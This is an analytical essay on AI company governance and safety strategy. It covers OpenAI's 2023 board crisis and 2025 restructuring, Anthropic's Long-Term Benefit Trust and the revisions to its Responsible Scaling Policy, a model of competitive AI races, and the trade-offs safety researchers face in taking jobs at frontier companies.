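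Directors who distrust the chief executive need another source of information, and theirs was limited. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, based largely on screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He did not check some of Murati's claims with the people they concerned, and he knew of no director who had spoken to the witnesses named in the memo. He testified that the experience had taught him the importance of firsthand knowledge, and that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

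Murati, the memo's main source, stood by the substance of her complaint at the trial. She testified that her concern was that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026)). Secrecy still hurt the board, which had not prepared the staff, the investors or the public for its decision and did not explain it well afterwards.

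Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI over several years. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had no warning and could not get a clear answer about the reasons. He called the episode "amateur city." By November 18 Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company, and Nadella offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone else who left OpenAI. He said he was afraid that the staff would leave together and join a competitor. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

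Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the board. It made the threats more credible, she said, and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back (Luciano-Adams). Some invented numbers show how. Suppose the directors valued OpenAI under a new chief executive at 100, OpenAI with Altman back in charge at 60, and the outcome in which most of the staff left at 10. If p is the chance that the staff leave, refusing to reinstate Altman is worth

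100(1 − p) + 10p = 100 − 90p.

This is better than 60 only if p is below about 44%. An offer of jobs at Microsoft raises p, because employees can leave together and continue the same work. It also makes their leaving worse for the board, since they would then build the same systems at a company not controlled by a nonprofit. If that outcome is worth −20 instead of 10, the board should give way once p reaches 33%.

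The same reasoning makes sense of Toner's reply when OpenAI's executives warned that the company would be destroyed without Altman. She said that its destruction could be consistent with its mission, and some employees never forgave the board for the remark. A charity that exists to make AI safe might prefer to shut down a dangerous project. But Microsoft's offer meant that destroying OpenAI would probably not have stopped the project.

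Over the weekend, the directors discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

Microsoft also influenced who replaced the directors, although it had no formal right to do so. Nadella objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to competitors, and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board the following March. He testified that Altman and others had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them (GeekWire). Bret Taylor, who became chairman, noted that the outgoing board had technically appointed the new one. Even if both statements are true, Microsoft had great influence over the board of a company that depended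 on its computers. Nadella said he had proposed mostly business leaders because he did not think safety was the problem.

It is unclear how much safety had to do with Altman's dismissal. Toner described the cause as "a pattern of behavior" rather than any single event (Newsday). OpenAI's March 2024 summary of an outside law firm's review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. It also said that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI wrote the summary under its new board, so it is not a neutral source. If the summary is right, though, the directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and lost the dispute for other reasons.

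In the crisis, four of the six board votes were not enough to win when nearly all the staff could leave together. But this is one badly managed case, so it cannot show that a nonprofit board will always lose to employees and investors. A board that had consulted senior staff first, checked its evidence and published its reasons might have won.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety. Tallinn led its first large investment round, of $124 million. He argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, whom he considered a good representative of his worries, and did not take one himself (Semafor). Muehlhauser served on the board until May 2024.

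Anthropic meanwhile designed a more permanent arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in September 2023. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. Under the original plan, the number of directors it chose would grow in stages to a majority of the board. The plan called for five trustees, none with a financial stake in Anthropic. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so neither the founders nor the investors can fill a vacancy. They are also entitled to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company.

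A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the powers of Anthropic's trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic called this a failsafe, and there is a case for one, since nobody elected the trustees and they might use their power badly. But the 2023 announcement did not give the thresholds, without which readers cannot tell how secure the trust is. Its security also depends heavily on how many votes the founders hold, because they could either block investors who wanted to weaken the trust or join them.

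The trust appointed Jay Kreps, who runs a software company, as a director in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a cofounder of Netflix, in 2025. Kreps joined as Muehlhauser left, so a business executive replaced someone who had spent his career on AI risk. The trustees may have thought an executive would be more effective with colleagues who also come from business. Two of the first five trustees also left within about seven months of the announcement, including Paul Christiano, who took a job in government.

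The trust's powers work slowly. Trustees who disliked a planned release could not stop it themselves. They would have to persuade the directors or replace enough of them to change the vote, and the new directors would still face the managers and staff who wanted to go ahead. Dismissing Anthropic's chief executive could easily produce the same threats that OpenAI's board faced. The trust is better suited to choosing, over several years, directors who will ask hard questions before a crisis.

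### The OpenAI Foundation after 2025

OpenAI restructured in October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. But the Foundation can appoint and remove all of the company's directors, so its control does not depend on the size of its stake.

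The Foundation's safety and security committee can also require the company to reduce a risk, even by stopping the release of a model. This power is narrower than the power to dismiss a chief executive and probably easier to use, because employees who would resign over the loss of Altman might accept a two-month delay. The best evidence of the committee's independence would be a case where it held back a model the company badly wanted to release.

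The committee has to act through people who have duties to both the nonprofit and the company. In May 2026, seven of the nonprofit's eight directors, including Altman, made up the company's board, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff asked whether the nonprofit controlled the company or the reverse. Taylor testified that the two had the same mission and that the new structure made it easier to attract the investment the mission required.

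Shared directors do solve one problem from 2023, because people who sit on the company's board should not have to learn about its products from Twitter. However, when the Foundation reviews a company decision, almost all of the reviewers have already taken part in making it. The Foundation also had little staff to advise it, so a director who doubted one of the company's safety reports would have had to rely largely on the company itself. Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employee at the nonprofit before March 2026 (GeekWire).

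The nonprofit's claim on profits also changed. Under the 2023 agreement with Microsoft, investors and the nonprofit were to receive target returns totaling $275 billion, and the nonprofit would keep anything beyond that. Microsoft's target was $92 billion and the nonprofit's was about $6 billion, a little over 2% of the total. The investors' targets were due to grow by 20% a year from 2025, which would have increased the profits needed before the nonprofit received the remainder. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, thought the nonprofit had given up a great deal without properly valuing what it received. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked which part of its mission it could not afford, and Schizer answered that it could have had more (The Mendocino Voice).

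The OpenAI Foundation's $200 billion lets it do a great deal of good through grants, but doesn't make it a stronger supervisor of the company. Most of the money is in OpenAI shares, so the Foundation loses money whenever its decisions lower the company's value. The attorneys general required the directors to set stockholders' interests aside on questions of safety and security. This gives directors who want to delay a release a legal justification to offer investors, but it has less effect on directors who are reluctant to ask for a delay.

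### Getting a right, keeping it and using it

A formal right changes a company's behavior only if someone obtains it, still has it when an important decision comes, and can then use it. If each of these had an even chance, independent of the others, the right would work about one time in eight. In practice the chances are not independent, since companies may be more willing to grant rights they expect never to matter.

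Getting formal rights over an AI company has been the easiest part, at least for people who arrived early. Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and DeepMind's founders all bargained when a company wanted money or was for sale. By the time of the 2026 trial, OpenAI was worth $852 billion, and $30 million would have bought less than 0.004% of it. A funder that wants rights over a leading company today would need to find one that is still small, or persuade a government to require those rights.

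Rights over a company are hard to keep when they belong to an individual. Open Philanthropy's influence at OpenAI depended on Karnofsky, and when he left, his successor did not represent the funder, which had no evident right to name a replacement. Toner had previously worked at Open Philanthropy and may have shared many of its views, but that was a fortunate appointment the funder could not count on. Anthropic's trust handles succession better because the trustees fill their own vacancies. DeepMind's ethics board was weaker than either arrangement because the company it was supposed to oversee had a say in choosing its members and could keep the board's work secret.

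The hardest part of formal control has been using it. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had the votes and the legal authority to remove the chief executive, but they lacked good information, a successor the staff would accept, and any way to stop Microsoft from hiring the people they needed. A funder negotiating for a board seat could address some of these problems in advance. It could ask that directors have their own staff and the right to question employees without going through the chief executive, and that a large investor agree not to recruit the company's employees during a dispute. Such terms are less exciting than a board seat and probably cheaper, and all of them would have helped OpenAI's directors.

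## Founding a leading AI company to influence the industry

People who start their own AI company can decide what it builds and when to release it without bargaining for a board seat, at least while investors and staff support them. Anthropic's founders took this route in 2021 and also hoped to change how their rivals behaved. They believed this would work best if Anthropic was among the leading companies, a position only a few can hold.

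### The case for being at the front

Anthropic made the first half of its case in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since supplied much of the rest. The argument has four steps:

1. Powerful AI will probably arrive soon, and nobody is likely to stop it. More computing power makes models better in a predictable way, and the amount used for the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year.
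2. Safety researchers need the most capable models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models.
3. A careful company at the front can show that safer practices are affordable, and its rivals will copy them.
4. Such a company can also warn governments with evidence from its own models, which outsiders don't have.

The second step explains why the founders started a company instead of a research institute. Companies could give outside researchers the access they need, but nobody could count on that in 2021. Anthropic admitted in 2023 that this step created "a difficult trade-off", because research on the most capable models could lead to dangerous ones sooner. It said it generally did not publish work on making models more capable. It had also trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for research instead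 of releasing it.

Amodei calls the third step a "race to the top", in which other companies can adopt published safety methods and may also match a practice that helps Anthropic hire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) distinguishes this from building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. When a recruit says they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

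The recruiting story partly answers an early objection. In *Anthropic*, Matuschak complained that the 2023 statement did not discuss the incentives of founders, funders and employees, who would all gain from going faster, or explain why other companies would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Recruiting gives rivals a reason to pay attention, but they can show interest in a practice without adopting it, and recruiting gives them no reason to copy practices that candidates can't see or don't care about.

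OpenAI's founders had also given safety as a reason for starting a company. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy would not be enough. It also promised that if another careful project came close to building general AI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Safety-minded founders had therefore already tried this strategy before Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI because they disliked the result.

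### Who started the scaling policies

Anthropic's main example of other companies copying it is its Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise to match its safeguards to the measured abilities of its models. For instance, if tests showed that a model could help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to add stricter protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a careers guide updated in 2024, says more cautiously that the policy "seems to have influenced" both.

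Anthropic was the first of the three to publish, but it did not develop the idea alone. On March 8, 2023, it announced plans to build models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an outside organization test the models. On the same day, Karnofsky began a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy to work on such standards. He had written that some AI companies were already interested, and that he wanted to help the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and others work out the details. ARC's evaluation team, which later became METR, had been testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

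Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. A week later, ARC's evaluators published an explanation of such policies and recommended them to other developers. The British government also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. OpenAI released a first version of its Preparedness Framework in December, and DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks.

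The order of events is consistent with the other companies copying Anthropic, but also with all three responding to the same evaluators and governments. Karnofsky was not a wholly separate influence, since he was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Anthropic probably deserves credit for going first and giving the others a worked example. The evaluators had no power to impose a standard, so they needed a willing company. But OpenAI was already working with the same evaluators and under pressure from the same governments, so it would probably have published something similar within a year or so even without Anthropic's example.

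### From a promise to pause to public goals

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to ["temporarily pause training of more powerful models"]() if its models improved faster than its safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic described two levels of safeguards in detail and left the higher ones largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

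Anthropic has revised the policy repeatedly and keeps a public record of the changes (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024, the company admitted several small lapses. For example, it had finished one set of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

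In May 2025, Anthropic used its stricter set of safeguards for the first time. That same month, it narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The change may have been sensible, since such insiders are very hard to stop, but a company that sets its own standards can also weaken them shortly before it has to meet them.

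The largest change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the promise to pause. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves the most demanding safeguards into the second group. Anthropic now publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress. It kept the principle that more capable models need stronger protection, and added risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. An April revision let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

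Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- Its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer laboratory studies were ambiguous and took so long that better models were available before they ended.
- Governments had moved slowly and were putting competitiveness and growth ahead of safety.
- One company could not meet the highest requirements alone. The research organization RAND had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state attackers was not currently possible.

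Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive put it more bluntly in an interview with *Time*, seeing no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". But a promise to pause matters most when competitors are going ahead, because a company gives up little by pausing when everyone else has stopped too.

Someone at Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the company had always been free to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The author conceded that the policy could easily be mistaken for a binding promise, and many outsiders did see it that way. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many people who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic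 had broken its word. The impression also helped Anthropic, since a promise that looks binding does more to attract recruits and shame rivals than one the company can openly revise.

The first reason also weakens the fourth step of Anthropic's founding argument. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it strong evidence to show governments and other companies. Anthropic says this had little effect because its uncertainty about the tests made its case weak.

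A similar problem arose later in 2026 with a threshold for AI research, which concerns whether AI is doubling the speed at which AI capabilities improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reported that five days after that review, Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold for doubled progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that its newest model had probably not met the threshold by itself.

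Twenty days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay, and that he wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. Anthropic therefore slowed down without a promise that forced it to, although it chose when to stop and for how long.

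### Why another competitor can make a race more dangerous

A new company may set a good example and still leave its rivals with less time to be careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2013) gives a simple model of this effect. Several teams race to build a powerful AI, and each chooses a level of caution, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus s, because caution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI is safe with probability s.

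In the paper's model, a team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity", or how much it minds losing to that rival.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's ability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by d. If the leader chooses caution s, the second team can just overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − d. Overtaking is worth about s − d to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team will therefore overtake if

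s − d > (1 − e)s, which means s > d/e.

The leader can choose a chance of safety no higher than d/e, where d is its lead over the next company and e is the level of enmity. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.6, it can choose at most a 60% chance of safety. If a new company enters 0.2 behind the leader, that maximum falls to 20%, even though the new company never wins.

More teams usually mean a smaller lead. If abilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). With full enmity, the average chance of a safe outcome is therefore 1/3 with two teams, 1/4 with three and 1/6 with five. More teams also make the race less safe if no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. But if each team knows only its own ability, and ability matters much more than cutting corners, more teams can make the race safer, because the weaker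 teams take most of the risks and a strong team is more likely to win.

The paper assumes that all the teams are equally hostile, but Anthropic's defenders would say that Anthropic is less hostile than the others. In the calculation above, the limit on the leader's caution depends on the enmity of the teams behind it. If the new company had an enmity of only 0.25, the leader could raise its caution to 0.2/0.25, or 80%, before the newcomer had any reason to overtake it. The original rival would still limit the leader's caution to 60%, so in this model a newcomer that would be happy to see a careful rival win does no harm.

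Anthropic's statements don't fully fit that description. Amodei thinks the race to the top works better for the company in the lead, and he opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In the model, a company with strong views about who should win has high enmity toward at least some rivals.

The model also leaves out the main benefit Anthropic hopes for, which is publishing methods that make everyone's AI safer without slowing anyone down. If Anthropic's research lets all companies be cautious with less delay, their AI could be safer even with smaller leads. Whether the company does more good than harm depends on whether this benefit outweighs the harm from smaller leads, and the model can't show which is larger.

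Speeding up AI development is not always harmful. 80,000 Hours considers acceleration a very powerful argument against most jobs at AI companies, but notes that computing power would keep growing during a slowdown. Someone could later use all of it at once, which would make progress faster and leave less time to adapt. A careful company might also take a place that a reckless one would otherwise have filled. Both arguments depend on details, such as whether investors would otherwise have funded another company.

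### Sacrifices and commercial pressure

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed nine things that made him doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety, and Amodei replied with nine things that he said had cost the company money. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by waiting.

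He also cited Anthropic's strict filters on biology questions, which competitors have used as a selling point against the company. He also mentioned its refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, its dispute with the US Department of War, and its support for California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. He said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of the law when regulation was politically risky for the company. Of these examples, the biology filters are the best evidence for the race to the top, because Anthropic says some other companies have since built similar ones.

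*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Calvin's list, which included a team designing the company's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. The list also included the weaker scaling policy and a leaked draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. After an agreement on superintelligence at the White House, Anthropic had said that "you can't do safety from second place".

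According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replied that the chips, computing deals and research spending were ordinary business and predated his September call for the industry to slow down. He defended the changes to the scaling policy as necessary flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have better handled the draft bill, the comment about second place and a letter to Congress about its models' break-ins, and he took responsibility. Mowshowitz accepted that many of Amodei's nine decisions had been expensive, but thought that in several cases other considerations had forced Anthropic to act as it did.

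The reply about ordinary business does not address the main worry. A company that has committed to buying $500 billion of computing power needs revenue to pay for it, so any later slowdown becomes more expensive. Anthropic could find it hard to stop even if few of its individual deals were reckless.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators who had seen internal data concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), they attributed much of the change to help from AI itself. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Companies rarely give outsiders such access, and Anthropic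 had both safety and commercial reasons for the redactions, but readers cannot check the conclusion themselves.

Anthropic's training delay in November is its most direct attempt so far to set an example of slowing down. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. Investors may have thought that six weeks would cost the company little money, which would make the delay weak evidence of sacrifice, or they may have valued the reputation for care, which would support Amodei's view that markets can reward safety. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. That statement is encouraging but easy to make, and it would mean much more if OpenAI also delayed a model.

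Some critics would want more than a few further sacrifices of this size. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) argues that anyone who builds a technology that might kill everyone, on the grounds that others would do it less safely, takes on a duty to do everything possible to change those circumstances. Amodei now proposes changing them through laws that would require outside evaluators inside companies and limit how fast AI may improve itself. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible. But he rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, so he and his strongest critics still disagree about what the company should ask for.

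### What a comparison without Anthropic would have to show

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith tried to compare the world with one that had no Anthropic. He concluded that the company was probably good for the world because it was unusually likely to do useful things that only frontier companies can do, and he thought this outweighed its part in speeding up the AI race. But he was less sure than he would have liked, and he was about to take a job there.

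A fuller comparison would need at least an estimate of how much safer Anthropic has made other companies and an estimate of how much sooner it has brought powerful AI. Suppose Anthropic cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 18% by improving practices across the industry, and that each extra year of preparation would cut the risk by 4 percentage points. Anthropic would then do more harm than good if it brought powerful AI forward by more than six months. If half of those better practices would have spread without Anthropic, the limit would be three months.

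The history of scaling policies suggests that Anthropic caused similar frameworks to appear somewhat earlier, but nobody knows how much safer those frameworks made any company's models. It is also unknown how much sooner the whole industry will reach a dangerous system, because METR's estimate covers only the speed of one company's work, and rivals may be speeding up for the same reasons.

It is also hard to say what Anthropic's staff and investors would have done without the company. The founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it more careful, or helped it move faster. Many of the safety researchers now at Anthropic might have worked for nonprofits or other companies. Its investors might have funded less careful companies, or something other than AI. Carlsmith's comparison could favor Anthropic or count against it depending on these guesses, and someone who has accepted a job or shares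 from the company has a reason to prefer the guesses that make it look good.

Internal documents could narrow the range. Drafts written at OpenAI and DeepMind before September 2023 would show how far each company had got with its own framework. Records of release decisions would show whether either company rushed out a model because of Claude, or added a safeguard because job candidates asked about it. The companies hold nearly all of this material, though litigation can make some of it public, as Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows.

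## Where safety researchers work, and who gains from hiring them

Anthropic and its competitors hire from the same small pool of safety researchers as nonprofits, universities and governments. An hour a researcher spends working for one employer is unavailable to the others, so competition for staff resembles competition for board seats. But training programs can enlarge the pool, and anyone can use published findings, whichever employer paid for them. Hiring a researcher away from a nonprofit may therefore increase or reduce the total amount of safety research.

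### Counting the workforce

Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022, 300 of them in technical research and 100 in policy and other nontechnical work. His update, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, put the total at 1,100. He estimated most organizations' safety staff from their websites.

The number of people in technical research doubled to about 600, a little faster than its long-term growth of 21% a year. The number in nontechnical work grew fivefold, but part of that increase is probably not real. About 200 of the 500 nontechnical workers in 2025 were at organizations that began in 2023 or later, such as the European AI Office. The other 300 were at organizations that already existed in 2022, so either those organizations tripled their staff or the earlier estimate missed many people.

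The 2025 list undercounts safety researchers in some places and overcounts them in others. One reader pointed out that it left out many Chinese research groups. Another, who worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there did relevant work.

The numbers for companies are the least certain. McAleese counts 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, together about 15% of the technical total. He based these figures partly on what the companies publish, so he would have missed people whose work isn't published. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 safety staff at four companies, or 3.4% of their employees, with about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

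Olson's number for OpenAI is 13 times McAleese's, although the two counts are only about six months apart. Most of the gap is presumably due to different definitions of safety work. Someone who builds filters against harmful requests works on safety, but McAleese was looking for research on the risks of advanced AI. Replacing McAleese's company figures with Olson's count raises the companies' share of technical safety staff from about 15% to about 40%.

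### What training programs add

MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, began as a side project of some students linked to a Stanford group. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the funder gave MATS $250,000 in 2019, and the first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with about 100 fellows, and accepts 4% to 7% of applicants. It reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. The CEO mentions in the letter that his wife works at MATS.

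The 80% figure doesn't show how many of these people MATS brought into the field. MATS turns away more than nine applicants in ten, so it can choose people who would probably have found a safety job anyway, perhaps a year later.

It is also unclear how many graduates go to companies. MATS names one who became a research scientist at Anthropic and has mentored later fellows, and another, Joseph Bloom, who heads model transparency at Britain's AI Security Institute. MATS surveyed 123 alumni in 2025, but the results can't show how many work at companies rather than elsewhere. In every cohort listed, more than 80% of respondents were at an AI safety organization and at least half were at a frontier lab, so the categories must overlap. Alumni with good news were also more likely to reply. In an informal count of about 650 alumni of nine fellowships, only about 4.5% were at frontier companies outside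 the safety teams, which suggests that few go straight into making models more capable.

In the survey, 32 fellows said the program had improved their skills, 30 that it had strengthened their résumé, 24 that it had given them professional connections, and 21 that they had got a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to the work the field can do, while a stronger résumé is mostly a positional gain.

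Late in 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said there were plenty of talented beginners but too few senior people to supervise them. An organization without enough supervisors hires only people who can work unsupervised, even if it has money for more staff. Research fellowships may produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the whole workforce of 2025, so one more graduate probably adds less than one more supervisor. The interviewees also expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI takes over more of it.

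### Reasons to take a company job

80,000 Hours considers some jobs at frontier companies among the best for reducing risk, namely those in alignment research, safety policy design, and security against model theft. Its 2024 ranking of the companies is out of date, but most of its reasons for favoring these jobs don't depend on it. Company researchers can use better models, more computing power and information that outsiders can't get.

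Safety researchers at frontier companies are also closer to the point where a method goes into use, which is where published research is most likely to fail. According to interviews by MATS, putting a safety method into a commercial model is a separate skill that people can learn only at a frontier company. Engineers have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at following instructions or writing code. However, the companies fill most of these jobs with their own engineers, so a safety researcher who joins to apply methods may end up writing papers instead.

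In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its model Claude should behave. That job exists only inside a company. Carlsmith acknowledged a strong objection that most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey such a document, so writing it well does little good if the company can't get its models to follow it. He thought the work was still worth trying because a model could also do great harm by following flawed instructions, and because the document might matter in ways nobody had foreseen.

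### Reasons to refuse one

Most jobs at these companies help them build more capable models sooner, and safety research sometimes does too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Researchers regard it as an alignment technique, and it also made chatbots much easier to sell. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance. People who advise refusing every such job think most of the companies' safety work enables or excuses the next, larger model without solving the hard problems. The two sides disagree mainly about whether today's methods will still work on systems smarter than people. If they won't, the research's more lasting effect is the time lost to faster development.

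Pay makes it hard for safety staff to leave large AI companies. They can earn millions of dollars a year, and companies often structure pay to reward staying. Shares give employees another reason to hope the company does well. Carlsmith planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, but he thought some risk of bias would remain.

Employees also can't always say what they think. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticizing the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Carlsmith settled his terms before joining Anthropic, which has to approve what he writes about his work there. He can publish anything else as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. A new graduate may not feel able to ask for such terms, though a well-known writer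 can.

Even without such rules, people tend to drift toward the views of those around them. 80,000 Hours advises employees to keep friends outside the company and spend time with people who care about the same risks. Carlsmith published his main views before he joined, so readers can check whether those views change. But he declined to promise that they wouldn't, because his new colleagues might be right.

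Taking a job can also look like an endorsement, as Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI did. Carlsmith tried to avoid that impression by writing that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He also wrote that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company develop superintelligence with today's knowledge. Few recruits publish such reservations, and most people who hear that a respected researcher has joined a company will never read them.

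Carlsmith conceded most to the objection that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about safety. Concentration can produce groupthink, make researchers reluctant to criticize one company, and leave the field badly exposed if that company fails. He called this a real concern but joined because he thought his own work would be more useful there. Many researchers could each be right about this and still end up more concentrated at one company than any of them would like.

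### Whether staff can change a company

80,000 Hours advises readers not to take a company job mainly to influence its culture or decisions. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a better chance of doing this than most employees. OpenAI set it up in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever co-led the team, and OpenAI publicly promised it 20% of the company's computing power. In spring 2024, several senior members left, citing a lack of support. OpenAI then dissolved the team, which had reportedly never received the promised computing power.

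A former employee told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of highly capable AI were being "increasingly marginalized" at OpenAI. Some prominent AI researchers thought at the time that worries about such AI were overhyped, and on their view OpenAI lost little. Even if they were right, the promise did not bind OpenAI, because nobody outside the company could enforce it and the team's members could do little except resign.

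The team's fate is imperfect evidence of what safety staff can achieve. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier, so his team may have lost support because its leader was on the losing side of a fight over the company. A team with no enemies among senior managers might have kept its share. But anyone who relies on a senior manager's goodwill risks that manager falling out of favor.

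Some safety researchers at the companies defend a more modest goal. In their experience, colleagues who build new models hate delays but don't much mind giving up 5% of the computing power, so safety teams can get substantial resources if they don't hold up releases. Skeptics reply that a team that never delays anything is an easy way for a company to look responsible. Both can be right, because a safety team may publish research that every company can use and still have almost no influence over what its own employer releases.

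Employees may have more influence when they leave. In February, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within the same week (Barrett, *AI safety shake-up*, 2026). In September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. His post had 159 million views, according to Newton (*The AI safety vibe shift*, 2026). Public attention to AI risk surged in the following days (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, 2026). Amodei and Altman also called for AI development to slow down that week (NPR, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026).

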